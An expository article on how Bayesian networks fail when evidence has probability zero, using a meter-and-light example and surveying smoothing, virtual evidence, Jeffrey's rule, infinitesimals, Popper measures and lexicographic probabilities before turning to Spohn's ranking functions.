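# Zero-probability evidence in Bayesian networks, and whether ranking functions or other plausibility measures should replace probability

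## How a Bayesian network uses conditioning, and what a zero does to it

A Bayesian network compactly describes a probability distribution over many variables. Engineers, doctors and forensic scientists use these networks to reason under uncertainty. They enter what they have observed, and a program computes revised probabilities for what they have not. This computation divides by the probability of the observations. If that probability is zero, the result is undefined, and the user gets no guidance just when they have observed something unexpected. Some proposed repairs keep probability but redefine what it means to condition on an event of probability zero. Others replace probability with a different measure of belief, most prominently the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, which grade disbelief in whole numbers. Researchers still disagree about how much the second approach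 offers that the first cannot.

A probability measure P gives every event a number from 0 to 1, gives 1 to the event that something or other happens, and adds up over events that exclude each other. Conditioning on an event E replaces P(A), for every event A, by

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Conditioning on E sets the probability of every outcome that conflicts with E to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by P(E) so that they sum to 1. The formula is defined only when P(E) is positive. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if learning Y doesn't change the probabilities for X once Z is known. In symbols, P(x given y and z) = P(x given z) for all values x, y and z.

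Huang and Darwiche (1996), in *Inference in Belief Networks*, a guide for programmers, define a Bayesian network by a graph and a set of tables. The graph has one node per variable and arrows that never form a cycle; an arrow runs from a parent to a child. Each variable has a conditional probability table, with one row for every setting of its parents, and the numbers in a row sum to 1. Multiplying the right entry from each table gives the probability of a complete setting of all the variables:

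P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents).

A Bayesian network can require far fewer numbers than a full table of the joint distribution. In Huang and Darwiche's example, which has eight on/off variables, the full table would need 255 independent numbers, while the network needs 19.

The saving comes from each variable being independent of its non-descendants given its parents. A graphical test called d-separation finds every other independence that follows from this. The test checks every path between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either a node in Z where two arrows do not meet head to head, or a node where two arrows do meet head to head and neither that node nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path, X and Y are independent given Z, whatever the numbers in the tables are.

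A Bayesian network uses conditioning throughout. Its table entries are conditional probabilities, and the independence that justifies multiplying them is an equation between conditional probabilities. The answer to a query is P(v given e), where the evidence e is the observed values of some of the variables. Huang and Darwiche compute P(v and e) for each value v and divide by the sum, which is P(e). A user who receives observations one at a time repeats that division after each one.

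### A meter and a light that disagree

Consider a network with three variables. The power P is off with probability 0.1. A meter M always shows the state of the power correctly. A light L is on with probability 0.95 if the power is on, and never if it is off. Arrows run from P to M and from P to L. (P before a bracket means probability; elsewhere it is the power.) Of the eight complete settings, three have positive probability:

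| P | M | L | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| on | on | off | 0.9 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| off | off | off | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| the five other settings | | | 0 |

Suppose someone reads the meter and finds M=off. This has probability 0.1, and conditioning on it raises the probability of P=off to 0.1/0.1 = 1. The person then sees that the light is on, but L=on has probability 0 under the revised distribution. Given both observations, the probability that the power is on and the probability that it is off are both 0/0.

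Taking the observations in the other order does not help. L=on has probability 0.855 and makes P=on certain, which gives M=off probability 0. Neither observation is unusual by itself, but the network cannot condition on both.

An electrician in this position would think that the meter may have failed or that the light may have a battery. The first explanation corresponds to the setting (P=on, M=off, L=on) and the second to (P=off, M=off, L=on). Both settings have probability zero, so the distribution gives no reason to find one explanation more credible than the other. If the probabilities were small but positive, we could compare the explanations by taking their ratio, but the ratio of two zeros is undefined.

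### Where the zeros come from

Some zeros in a network's probability tables represent logical contradictions. Suppose one variable counts the faulty valves in a plant and another records whether any valve is faulty. A count of three contradicts the answer "none", so any sensible table gives that combination probability zero. *Unity Smoothing for Handling Inconsistent Evidence in Bayesian Networks and Unity Propagation* (Lindskou, Tvedebrink and colleagues, 2022) calls such entries structural zeroes, which stay at zero no matter how much data arrives. They are common in networks that experts write by hand. If the evidence includes such a combination, either the report is wrong or someone defined the variables badly, and there is no belief about valves to revise. The null events that matter for this subject are logically possible but still have probability zero.

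The zeros in the power network are idealisations. Meters do fail, but a designer assigns probability 1 to a correct reading because failures are rare or because nobody has a figure for them. A zero here means "too unlikely to bother with", and it rules out possibilities that a user would want to consider after seeing unexpected evidence.

Estimating the tables from data also produces zeros. Each entry is usually estimated by taking the records in which the parents had a given setting and computing the share in which the variable had a given value. A combination that never appears in the records therefore gets zero. Such zeros are common, and not only in small samples. Lindskou and colleagues fitted networks to six public data sets. In one with 30,162 records of 15 variables, about half the cells in a table were zero on average. In another, with 195 records of 23 variables, most tables had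 zeros in more than three quarters of their cells.

A standard remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds a small count to every cell, which also overwrites the structural zeroes. Lindskou and colleagues instead change a table only when the evidence leaves it with no positive entries, and then give the observed value the same likelihood under every setting of the unobserved parents. In their worked example, Laplace smoothing with a count of 1 favours one value of an unobserved variable by almost two to one, only because that value has fewer records, while their method treats both values alike. Where there are no data, the answer therefore depends on how the zeroes are filled in. Their method would not apply to the power network, because each table keeps a positive entry. M=off leaves one in the meter's table (for P=off) and L=on leaves one in the light's table (for P=on), but the product of the tables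 is zero throughout.

Entering an observation can also introduce zeros. Programs usually treat an observation as certain, giving the observed value a weight of 1 and every other value a weight of 0. *Uncertain Evidence in Bayesian Networks*, by Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues, compares this with methods that allow for doubt, using a small network about snowfall and traffic. The snowfall variable has four ranges, and someone reports a depth of about 80 mm, on the border between the two highest. If the report is entered as certain evidence for the range from 40 to 80 mm, the probability of congestion is 0.96. If it is entered as virtual evidence, with the weight split evenly between the two highest ranges, the probability is 0.881. Virtual evidence works by adding a child node for the rough measurement and conditioning on that node, so it still involves a division. The two lower ranges also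 still have weight 0, so any later observation that requires light snow would make the division fail, as the lit lamp did. Uncertain evidence prevents this failure only if every value keeps some weight.

Zeros of this kind are hard to undo, because no later multiplication can turn a zero into a positive number. When a user withdraws an observation, the method that Huang and Darwiche describe has to reload the original tables and re-enter the remaining evidence. They mention alternatives that avoid this by using more storage and computation, but these generally cannot handle every withdrawal. The electrician needs a different operation in any case. Dropping the meter reading makes P=on certain, dropping the sighting of the light makes P=off certain, and the network provides no basis for choosing which to drop.

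Evidence can also have probability zero when it gives the exact value of a continuous variable. If snowfall has a smooth distribution, a depth of exactly 80 mm has probability zero, as does every other exact depth.

### Rows that the distribution leaves open

A zero can also leave part of a table with no effect on the joint distribution. Suppose the power network also has an alarm A, with P and M as parents. Its table has four rows, two of which describe situations with probability 0, since the meter always agrees with the power. In the row for P=on and M=off, for example, the probability that the alarm rings is multiplied by 0 in the joint distribution. If one designer writes 0.99 in that row and another writes 0.01, their networks still have the same joint distribution and give the same answer to every query whose evidence has positive probability.

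Lindskou and colleagues call such a row undefined and fill it uniformly, with 1/k for each of k values, reasoning that no prior knowledge bears on the case. This convention is reasonable for a row estimated from data but less convincing for one that an expert wrote. A designer who knows that the alarm sounds whenever meter and supply disagree has a good reason to enter 0.99. That number can be stored in the table but not in the joint distribution, so a network's tables may contain more information than the distribution they define.

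The definition of independence has a similar gap. In the power network, P blocks the only path between M and L, so L ought to be independent of M given P. Checking this at P=off and M=on requires the probability of L=on given both, which is undefined because the two never occur together. Huang and Darwiche give an alternative definition that they present as equivalent: P(x and y given z) = P(x given z) × P(y given z). This equation holds here because both sides are zero. The two definitions match only where the conditions have positive probability.

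Zeros also produce independences that d-separation does not find. Since M always matches P, someone who knows M learns nothing more about the light by also learning P. So L is independent of P given M and, as before, independent of M given P, yet L depends on the pair. In a strictly positive distribution, those two independences would make L independent of the pair. This law, called intersection, is the only one of the five standard laws of conditional independence that classically requires positive probabilities, as Sargsyan (2026) points out.

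### What inference algorithms do with a zero

The contradiction between the meter and the light shows up differently in different programs. The simplest exact method, variable elimination, multiplies the relevant tables and sums out the variables that the query does not mention. For the query about the power, it starts with the prior weights 0.9 (on) and 0.1 (off). It multiplies them by 0 and 1 for the reading M=off, then by 0.95 and 0 for the sighting L=on, so both products are 0. The last step divides each product by their sum, which is also 0, so the result is undefined.

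Junction-tree propagation, the standard exact method for larger networks, groups the variables into overlapping clusters and passes messages between neighbouring clusters about the variables they share. Each message is the new table for the shared variables divided by the old one. When both tables have a zero in the same place, the program sets 0/0 = 0. Such a division is not allowed in the final query, but it does no harm here.

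The clusters {P, M} and {P, L} share P. Entering M=off in the first cluster leaves weight 0 for P=on and 0.1 for P=off. The message to the second cluster multiplies that cluster's entries for P=on by 0. When a message comes back, its ratio for P=on is 0/0. This ratio multiplies the first cluster's entries for P=on, which are already zero, so setting 0/0 to 0 gives the same product as any other finite number would. Jensen's textbook chapter *Propagation in Bayesian networks* proves that this is always so, because wherever the old shared table has a zero, the receiving cluster has zeros in the matching places, and passing messages preserves that property.

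Setting 0/0 = 0 correctly keeps the joint weight at zero during message passing, but it cannot produce a conditional probability at the end of the computation. After both observations, every cluster table consists of zeros and sums to P(e) = 0. The answer to the query is now the ratio 0/0 itself, which is not multiplied by a zero that would make its assigned value irrelevant. Setting it to 0 would give the power probability 0 of being on and probability 0 of being off, which is not a probability distribution.

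Sampling methods replace exact sums with random draws, and their failures are harder to notice. The crudest version draws complete settings from the network and discards those that conflict with the evidence. In a five-variable example in Jensen's chapter, the evidence has probability 0.00282, so getting 100 usable draws takes more than 35,000 attempts. If the evidence has probability zero, every draw is discarded, however many are made.

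Likelihood weighting wastes fewer draws. It fixes the observed variables at their observed values, draws the others from their tables, and weights each draw by the probability of the observations given their parents. *Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks* (2013) lists robustness to deterministic tables among the method's advantages, since the method samples only from parents to children. This robustness holds only if the evidence is possible. With M=off and L=on, a draw of P=on has weight 0 × 0.95 and a draw of P=off has weight 1 × 0. Every weight is zero, so the estimate is again 0/0.

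A user who sees only zero weights cannot tell whether the evidence is impossible or merely very rare, because both produce the same output in a run of ordinary length. *Cutset Sampling with Likelihood Weighting* (2012) labels a network "unresolved" when every sample has weight zero. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probabilities of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (2012) describes the same difficulty for a method that computes a guaranteed minimum for P(e). With no positive weights, that minimum is zero, which is a valid lower bound for any evidence.

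Gibbs sampling starts from one complete setting that agrees with the evidence, then redraws each unobserved variable in turn from its distribution given the current values of the rest. It cannot start with the contradictory evidence, because every setting that agrees with that evidence has probability zero. The method can also fail with no evidence entered. If the power network starts with everything off, redrawing P while M=off gives off, redrawing M while P=off gives off, and the light stays off too. The sampler repeats this setting forever and estimates the probability of a power cut as 1, when the correct value is 0.1. If it started with the power on, it would estimate 0. *Prune Sampling* (2019) works through a two-variable example of the same problem, in which every sample equals (0,0). *Cutset Sampling for Bayesian Networks* (2011) gives the usual safeguard, which is that the conditions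 for convergence almost always hold if all the conditional probabilities are positive.

Users cannot always avoid the problem by checking the evidence beforehand. Finding a starting configuration for Gibbs sampling would show that the evidence has positive probability, but Jensen's chapter notes that finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every network. The clash between meter and light is easy to see in a three-variable network, but in a network with hundreds of deterministic tables a user may learn of a clash only when the division fails.

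### Conditioning that a proof checker will accept

Mathematicians can write P(A given B) and leave readers to assume that P(B) is not zero, but a definition in a proof checker has to deal with the zero case explicitly. Sargsyan formalised a large part of the theory of conditional independence, including d-separation, in Cubical Agda, a programming language whose compiler also verifies proofs. In this formalisation, defining conditioning on B requires a proof that P(B) is not zero. An earlier formalisation by Affeldt, Garrigue and Saikawa, in the proof assistant Coq, avoided the requirement with a division operator that returns zero when the divisor is zero.

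Sargsyan restricts both the distributions and the evidence. Sargsyan builds distributions by repeatedly mixing simpler ones, starting from single outcomes, and requires every mixing weight to lie strictly between 0 and 1, a condition called full support. Evidence is a likelihood, which gives each possible outcome a weight, and each of those weights must be positive. Every divisor is then positive and the conditioned distribution has full support again, so a program can condition repeatedly without reaching an undefined step. The intended weights are rational numbers because the program has to decide whether a given weight is zero, and no procedure can always do that for arbitrary real numbers, treated constructively.

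Sargsyan's guarantee makes it safe to update repeatedly, but only on evidence that leaves every outcome some weight. The second part of the restriction rules out an ordinary observation such as M=off, because it gives weight 0 to every outcome in which the meter shows something else. For ordinary observations, the user still has to supply a proof that the observed event has positive probability.

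Sargsyan's results on d-separation have a related limit. Sargsyan proves for every finite network that d-separated variables are independent in the interventional sense, where somebody sets a variable by replacing its table, without dividing. In the Bayesian sense, where somebody observes the value and divides by its probability, the proof covers only the elementary patterns: a chain, a fork with one common parent, and a collider with one common child. The power network is a fork, so the proof covers the independence of meter and light given the power, provided that the observed state of the power has positive probability.

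## Answers within probability theory, 1936 to 1986

Attempts to repair conditioning without leaving probability theory are older than Bayesian networks. Spohn (1986), in *The Representation of Popper Measures*, sorts them into four kinds. The first requires a positive probability for anything that could happen, the second allows infinitely small probabilities, and the third takes conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. The fourth, which mathematicians mostly use, is Kolmogorov's conditioning on a whole variable. It leaves conditional probabilities undetermined on a set of cases whose total probability is zero, and the clash between M=off and L=on in the power network is such a case.

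### Small numbers in place of the zeros

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap required a probability measure to give every possible event more than zero, and called this regularity. A network that meets the requirement never divides by zero. To apply it to the power network, let δ be the probability that the meter shows the wrong state, and γ the probability that the light is on when the power is off. Once someone has seen M=off and L=on, the two states of the power have these weights:

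- P=on: 0.9 × δ × 0.95 = 0.855δ
- P=off: 0.1 × (1 − δ) × γ, which is almost exactly 0.1γ

The odds of P=on to P=off are therefore about 8.55·δ/γ. If the meter errs once in 10,000 readings (δ = 10⁻⁴) and the light comes on without mains power once in a million cases (γ = 10⁻⁶), the odds are 855 to 1 that the power is on and the meter is wrong. If the two figures are swapped, the probability of P=on is only about 0.08, so the electrician should look for a battery in the light.

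Dividing both δ and γ by a thousand changes almost nothing, because the answer depends on their ratio. The zeros in the original tables don't give that ratio, so somebody has to supply it. Everyday use of the network is little help in choosing it. Given M=off alone, the probability that the power is off is 0.9991 with the first pair of figures and 0.99999 with the second, a difference few users would notice. Estimating a γ of one in a million from records would take several million observations of the light during power cuts.

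Designers who work from data usually set the small numbers by formula. Laplace smoothing replaces an entry's estimate of n/N, from n matching records out of N, with (n + α)/(N + kα), where α is the added count and k is the number of values the variable can take. As Lindskou and colleagues note, the result is the entry's expected value, given the data, for someone whose prior for the row was a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. Smoothing thus amounts to a prior opinion that treats all values of the variable alike.

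That opinion can determine the answer when evidence clashes. Suppose a designer has 10,000 records, 9,000 with the power on and 1,000 with it off, in which the meter never errs and the light never shines without power. With α = 1, the estimated probability of a wrong reading when the power is on is 1/9,002, and that of a stray light is 1/1,002. If the other figures are unchanged, the odds of P=on to P=off after the clash are 0.95 to 1, and with α = 0.01 they are the same to two decimal places. The odds are nearly even because the formula added one imaginary meter failure and one imaginary stray light to the data, not because of anything known about meters or lights.

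The choice of α matters more in other tables. In the worked example of Lindskou and colleagues, the odds are almost two to one when α = 1 and approach even as α grows. Their own method gives even odds whatever small number they put in the table.

Smoothing remains standard practice. *BayesInsights* (2026) describes a network that models software delivery at Bloomberg, built from more than 2,000 responses to a 20-question survey. Its designers kept zeros out of the network's probability tables by using BDeu, a variant of smoothing that spreads a fixed number of imaginary records evenly over each table.

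Replacing zeros with small positive probabilities can change what a variable means, as a medical example in *Variational inference with a quantum computer* (2021) illustrates. The original network has a node called "either", which is true exactly when the patient has lung cancer or tuberculosis. The researchers' method required positive probabilities, so they added a small ε to that node's table. They renamed the node "illness" because it could now be true of a patient who had neither disease.

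### Whether a reasoner may use zero at all

Some philosophers hold that rationality requires strictly positive probability. David Lewis argued in 1980 that it should make sense to condition on any proposition except the empty one, which the ratio formula permits only if every other proposition has positive probability. In the same year, Brian Skyrms gave a betting argument. Someone who gives A probability zero should think it fair to sell, for nothing, a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true, even though the seller can lose money and cannot make any.

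Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects both arguments. Lewis's depends on defining conditional probability as a ratio, which is optional. Skyrms's depends on the premise that a bet priced at exactly its expected value is always fair. Easwaran keeps only the weaker premise that a bet priced better than its expected value is favourable. When the price equals the expected value, other considerations can decide, such as whether one side can lose but cannot win. This weaker premise still supports the usual betting argument for the probability axioms, but not Skyrms's argument against zero probabilities.

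A more radical view is that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. Its defenders tend to measure belief in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because they can then update on evidence by addition. In decibels (ten times the logarithm to base 10), a probability of 0.0001 is about −40. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the proposition is true than if it is false adds 20, bringing the log odds to about −20. Probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can reach.

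Probability theory itself produces 0 and 1, since P(A given A) = 1 and P(A given not-A) = 0. This defeats the view if it bans those numbers, but not if it only advises against extreme prior beliefs, because both equations hold even when A has a probability of one half. However, ordinary conditioning violates that advice at the first observation. Once the electrician conditions on M=off, M=on has probability zero, however carefully the designer chose δ and γ. Anyone who wants to avoid 0 and 1 therefore needs another way to enter evidence.

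### Evidence entered with doubt

Virtual evidence, with which Ben Mrad and colleagues entered the borderline snowfall report, goes back to Judea Pearl in 1988. The user gives each value x of the observed variable a likelihood λ(x), the probability of getting this report if x is the true value. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) gives the resulting rule. For the observed variable itself it comes to

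new P(x) = λ(x)·P(x) / (the sum of λ(x′)·P(x′) over all values x′).

*Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) describes this as an established way to feed neural network predictions into Bayesian networks.

Suppose the electrician reads the meter correctly 99 times in 100, whatever it shows. The reading "off" gives P=on a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and P=off a weight of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. If the light is certainly on, these weights become 0.009 × 0.95 and 0.099 × 0. The division succeeds and makes P=on and M=on certain, so the electrician must have misread the meter. If the sighting of the light is also 99 per cent reliable, the odds are about 8.55 to 1 in favour of P=on. Setting δ = γ in the tables would give the same odds.

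The calculation works because the electrician's own mistakes can now explain the clash. But it cannot give positive probability to the explanations that the electrician had in mind. The setting in which the power is on and the meter really shows "off" started with probability zero, and multiplying by λ(x) leaves it at zero. To give a faulty meter positive probability, the designer has to treat the meter itself as a noisy sensor of the power and put a positive δ in the meter's table.

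The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different rule in 1965 for cases such as an observation by candlelight, after which a person has new probabilities for what was seen but no certainties. If E₁ to Eₙ are the exclusive possibilities and q₁ to qₙ their new probabilities, then

new P(A) = q₁·P(A given E₁) + … + qₙ·P(A given Eₙ).

*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) explains that Jeffrey's rule starts from the probability of each possibility in light of the evidence, while Pearl's starts from the probability of the evidence under each possibility.

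Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's virtual evidence can give very different results. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives the example of a disease with a prior probability of 1 per cent and a test that is positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 5 per cent of the healthy. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80 per cent sure that it is positive. The probability of disease is then about 12 per cent by Jeffrey's rule and about 3 per cent by virtual evidence. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief to fit a surprising situation and Pearl's to add evidence to what one already believes, but admits that this guidance is vague. The order of updates can also change the result under Jeffrey's rule, but not under Pearl's.

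The power network involves a surprise, but Jeffrey's rule cannot raise a probability of zero either. If A has probability zero, then so does A given every Eᵢ of positive probability, and the weighted sum is zero. If some Eᵢ itself has probability zero, the rule requires P(A given Eᵢ), which is undefined, as Easwaran points out. After conditioning on M=off, the electrician cannot use the rule to give L=on a new probability of 0.9.

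Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analysed and unified the two methods, and programs can convert one kind of input into the other. *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024) does this for observations that arrive during an emergency. The likelihood of each value is proportional to its new probability divided by its old one, so an old probability of zero causes the same failure. Both rules therefore need positive old probabilities, and neither can make a zero probability positive.

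### Infinitely small probabilities

Real-valued probabilities cannot always satisfy Carnap's requirement. At most n mutually exclusive events can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so if there are uncountably many possible outcomes, most must have probability zero. Spohn concluded that the requirement avoids the problem as far as standard probability theory allows but does not solve it. In 1980, Skyrms and Lewis proposed preserving the requirement by using infinitesimals, which the logician Abraham Robinson had made mathematically rigorous about twenty years earlier.

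A network with finitely many settings needs only a small part of this theory. In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern describes the smallest suitable number system, which contains the real numbers, a single infinitesimal ε, and all the numbers that arithmetic produces from them. The lowest power of ε in a number determines its order of magnitude, so 1,000ε² is smaller than ε. Every finite number in the system has a closest real number, called its standard part.

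When δ and γ are infinitesimal, the division for M=off and L=on works exactly as before. The odds below omit a factor of 1/(1 − δ), which is infinitesimally close to 1.

| δ | γ | Odds of P=on to P=off | Standard part of the probability of P=on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | 8.55/ε to 1 | 1 |
| ε | ε | 8.55 to 1 | 0.895 |
| ε | 3ε | 2.85 to 1 | 0.740 |
| ε² | ε | 8.55ε to 1 | 0 |

The advantage over small real numbers is that, for any evidence that had positive probability in the original network, the standard part of the answer is exactly the old answer. The designer therefore does not have to invent a failure rate that affects routine queries, but still has to decide whether meter failures and stray lights are of the same order and, if so, in what ratio.

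Lewis's second argument against zeros was that a person who assigns a proposition probability zero will refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. Infinitesimals solve this problem only in part. Easwaran shows that evidence with an ordinary positive probability leaves a proposition's infinitesimal probability infinitesimal, and that only evidence which itself has infinitesimal probability can make the proposition credible. In the power network, observing M=off and L=on together is such evidence.

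Much more must be specified when the set of outcomes is infinite. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, consider a fair lottery over all the natural numbers. To find the probability of an even winner, they compute the share of even tickets in each of many finite sets of tickets and treat the whole collection of shares as one new number. Two collections count as the same number if they agree on "most" of the finite sets, and they use a mathematical object called an ultrafilter to specify what counts as "most". A single ticket then has a positive probability smaller than every positive real number.

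Depending on the ultrafilter, the probability of an even winner is either exactly 1/2 or differs from 1/2 by an infinitesimal. The user also has to supply a weight for each outcome, because the construction otherwise makes all outcomes equally probable.

Easwaran argues that infinitesimal probabilities contain distinctions that correspond to nothing in a person's beliefs, and discusses an argument by Timothy Williamson about coins. Someone tosses a coin every second forever, and starts doing the same with a second coin one second later. Let A₁ be the event that the first coin always lands heads, A₂ that it lands heads on every toss after its first, and B that the second coin always lands heads. A₁ and B seem equally probable because they describe the same kind of sequence. B and A₂ seem equally probable because they concern tosses made at the same moments. If both judgements are right, A₁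 and A₂ are equally probable. But A₂ must be twice as probable as A₁, because A₁ also requires heads on the first toss, so A₁ must have probability zero. A defender of infinitesimals has to reject one of the two judgements.

These objections count against infinitesimals as a general account of belief, but they do not affect the power network, which has eight settings and needs only powers of one ε.

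### Conditional probability without the division

The remaining approach is to stop defining P(A given B) by a ratio and lay down axioms for it directly. Halpern credits Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti, whose paper appeared in 1936, with the first formal treatments, and traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Alfréd Rényi published the simplest axioms in 1955. They assume a stock of non-empty events, called conditions, on which one may condition. As Spohn states them:

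1. For each condition B, the function P(· given B) is a probability measure, and P(B given B) = 1.
2. P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) · P(B given C), whenever C and "B and C" are conditions.

If the sure event is allowed as a condition, the absolute probability of A is its probability given that event. Taking C as the sure event turns the second axiom into P(A and B) = P(A given B) · P(B). If P(B) is positive, dividing by it gives the old formula. If P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(A given B). The axioms therefore allow the electrician's missing probability to exist but do not determine its value, so the user has to state it, much as with δ/γ.

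According to *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces* (2019), Rényi wanted to include measures whose total is infinite, which is a different motive from the electrician's. One such measure gives every whole number the same weight. No ordinary probability measure can do this, but given that a number lies between 1 and 10, each of the ten can still have probability 1/10. Statisticians use such measures as "improper" priors, which *Conditional probability and improper priors* (2020) relates to Rényi's spaces.

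How much the axioms rule out depends on which events can serve as conditions. Halpern gives an example with four outcomes in which the only conditions are the pairs. Suppose that, given the pair being compared, outcome 3 is twice as probable as outcome 1, outcome 2 is twice as probable as outcome 4, outcomes 1 and 2 are equally probable, and so are 3 and 4. Each comparison is consistent by itself, and the second axiom never applies to two different pairs, since no pair lies inside another. Yet together the comparisons imply that outcome 3 is four times as probable as itself. The axioms would exclude this if the set of all four outcomes were also a condition.

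Popper's version, as Spohn presents it, adds that any event with positive probability under some condition is itself a condition. A Popper measure is full if every non-empty event is a condition. A network needs a full measure to accept every logically possible piece of evidence. Researchers who follow de Finetti study "coherent" conditional probabilities, for which the set of conditions need not meet the requirement that Popper's version adds. Popper's own axioms apply to sentences and even allow a contradiction as a condition, in which case every sentence has probability 1.

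Another argument for strictly positive probability is that a measure with zeros treats a possible event like a contradiction. A full Popper measure can distinguish the two. Easwaran suggests counting A as more likely than B when P(A given A or B) is greater than P(B given A or B). A possible null event then ranks above a contradiction, and one null event can rank above another, although all have absolute probability zero.

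### A list of measures, consulted in order

An ordered list of ordinary measures can serve the same purpose as a two-place function. To find P(A given E), one takes the first measure in the list that gives E a positive probability and conditions it on E in the usual way. Such a list is called a lexicographic probability because one compares its entries in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. If a wrong meter is infinitely more credible than a light with its own supply, the following list works for the power network, with settings in the order power, meter, light.

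| Measure | Settings with positive probability | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| μ₀ | (on, on, on) 0.855; (on, on, off) 0.045; (off, off, off) 0.1 | none |
| μ₁ | (on, off, on) 0.855; (on, off, off) 0.045; (off, on, off) 0.1 | wrong meter |
| μ₂ | (off, off, on) 1 | stray light |
| μ₃ | (off, on, on) 1 | both |

Given M=off alone, μ₀ still applies, and the power is certainly off. M=off and L=on together have probability zero under μ₀, so the user turns to μ₁. The only matching setting there has the power on, so P=on has probability 1. The list of measures also handles evidence that only implies a fault. If the meter and power disagree, the power is on with probability 0.9 and the light is on with probability 0.855. A designer who thinks the two single faults are comparably likely would put them in the same measure. With equal fault rates, P=on would then have probability 0.895 given M=off and L=on.

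The second of Rényi's axioms holds the entries together. Let N be the event that there is some fault or other, and suppose the designer has settled that P(· given N) is μ₁. Writing E for M=off and L=on, the axiom requires

P(P=on and E given N) = P(P=on given E) · P(E given N).

The left side and the last factor are both 0.855, so P(P=on given E) must be 1. Once a designer has stated beliefs about faults in general, those beliefs determine the answer for this fault.

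Halpern describes how to recover the list from a full Popper measure when there are finitely many settings. The first measure is the absolute probability. The second comes from conditioning on everything outside the smallest set to which the first gives probability 1. This repeats until no settings remain. Here the first step removes the three fault-free settings, and conditioning on the other five yields μ₁.

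Bas van Fraassen proved in 1976 that well-ordered families of measures can represent Popper measures in general, including those that are only finitely additive, meaning that probabilities need to add up only over finitely many exclusive events. Spohn found this result incomplete because the family was not unique and its ordering mattered less than it seemed to. He proved a stronger theorem for countably additive measures, whose probabilities also add up over infinite sequences of exclusive events. Each such Popper measure corresponds to exactly one list of countably additive probability measures in which each measure gives probability 1 to some set that all the earlier ones give zero. Conversely, every such list generates a Popper measure. The Popper measure is full exactly when every nonempty event gets positive probability from at least one measure on the list. The list may be infinitely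 long, but if any measures on it give an event positive probability, one of them comes first.

The theorem fails without countable additivity, as shown by an example that Halpern attributes to Robert Stalnaker. Let the outcomes be the natural numbers, and let the events be the finite sets and their complements. All members of a finite set are equally probable given that set, and every finite set has probability zero given an infinite event. No list of measures can generate this Popper measure, because the first measure on the list to give any finite set a positive probability would have to give every number the same positive probability, and enough of these would add up to more than 1.

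The list also explains how Popper measures relate to infinitesimals. Halpern combines the measures into one by giving each later entry a higher power of ε as its weight:

(1 − ε − ε² − ε³)·μ₀ + ε·μ₁ + ε²·μ₂ + ε³·μ₃.

Under this measure the probability of P=on given M=off and L=on is 0.855ε/(0.855ε + ε²), whose standard part is 1, as the list requires. Brickhill and Horsten prove a general version for finitely additive measures. For every Popper function there is a strictly positive measure with infinitesimals whose conditional probabilities differ from the function's by at most an infinitesimal, and the converse also holds. They use this to answer the worry that Popper's axioms might permit numbers unconnected to any intuitive idea of probability.

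The representations still differ in how much they can express. In another of Halpern's examples, there are two outcomes. The first measure gives each a probability of 1/2, and the second gives all its weight to outcome 1. A person with these beliefs prefers a bet on outcome 1 to an equal bet on outcome 2, but switches if the prize on outcome 2 is raised by any real amount. A Popper measure cannot express this slight preference because it uses only the first measure that applies. A list whose measures overlap or a measure with infinitesimals can express it. The difference matters for a theory of choice, but not for a user who only wants conditional probabilities from a network.

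For such a user, the ordered list gives a real-valued answer for any evidence that is logically possible and leaves the original answers unchanged, but the designer has to rank the faults and state probabilities within each rank. The axioms also cover only conditioning from the original two-place function. Once the electrician has adopted P(· given M=off) as an ordinary measure, L=on again has probability zero, and the electrician can use the list only by returning to the original function and conditioning on both observations together.

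## The problem of the next revision, and Spohn's ranking functions, 1976 to 1988

A reasoner who conditions a full Popper measure on a surprise and keeps only the result has no guidance for a second surprise. Harper (1976) drew attention to this limit in *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals*, writing that Popper functions let people correct what they once accepted, but only "as far as one correction".

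Returning to the original two-place function and looking up P(A given B and E) helps only while B is compatible with E, as L=on is with M=off. Suppose the electrician has concluded from those two observations that the meter is wrong, then checks it again and sees that the needle has been pointing to "on" all along. M=on contradicts the earlier M=off, so the event to condition on is now empty. A full Popper measure is defined for every event except that one, so it gives no revised probabilities after something as ordinary as discovering a misread dial.

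### The same gap in plain belief

Spohn (1988), in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, found the same gap in theories of plain belief, where a person believes a proposition, disbelieves it, or does neither. The standard theory of how such beliefs change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Huber's *Ranking Theory* introduces it with the example of a woman who believes that Tuesday will be rainy, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always right. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She has to give up either her belief about Wednesday or her belief about forecasts, and logic alone does not determine which. AGM therefore adds an "entrenchment" ordering, which ranks her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up.

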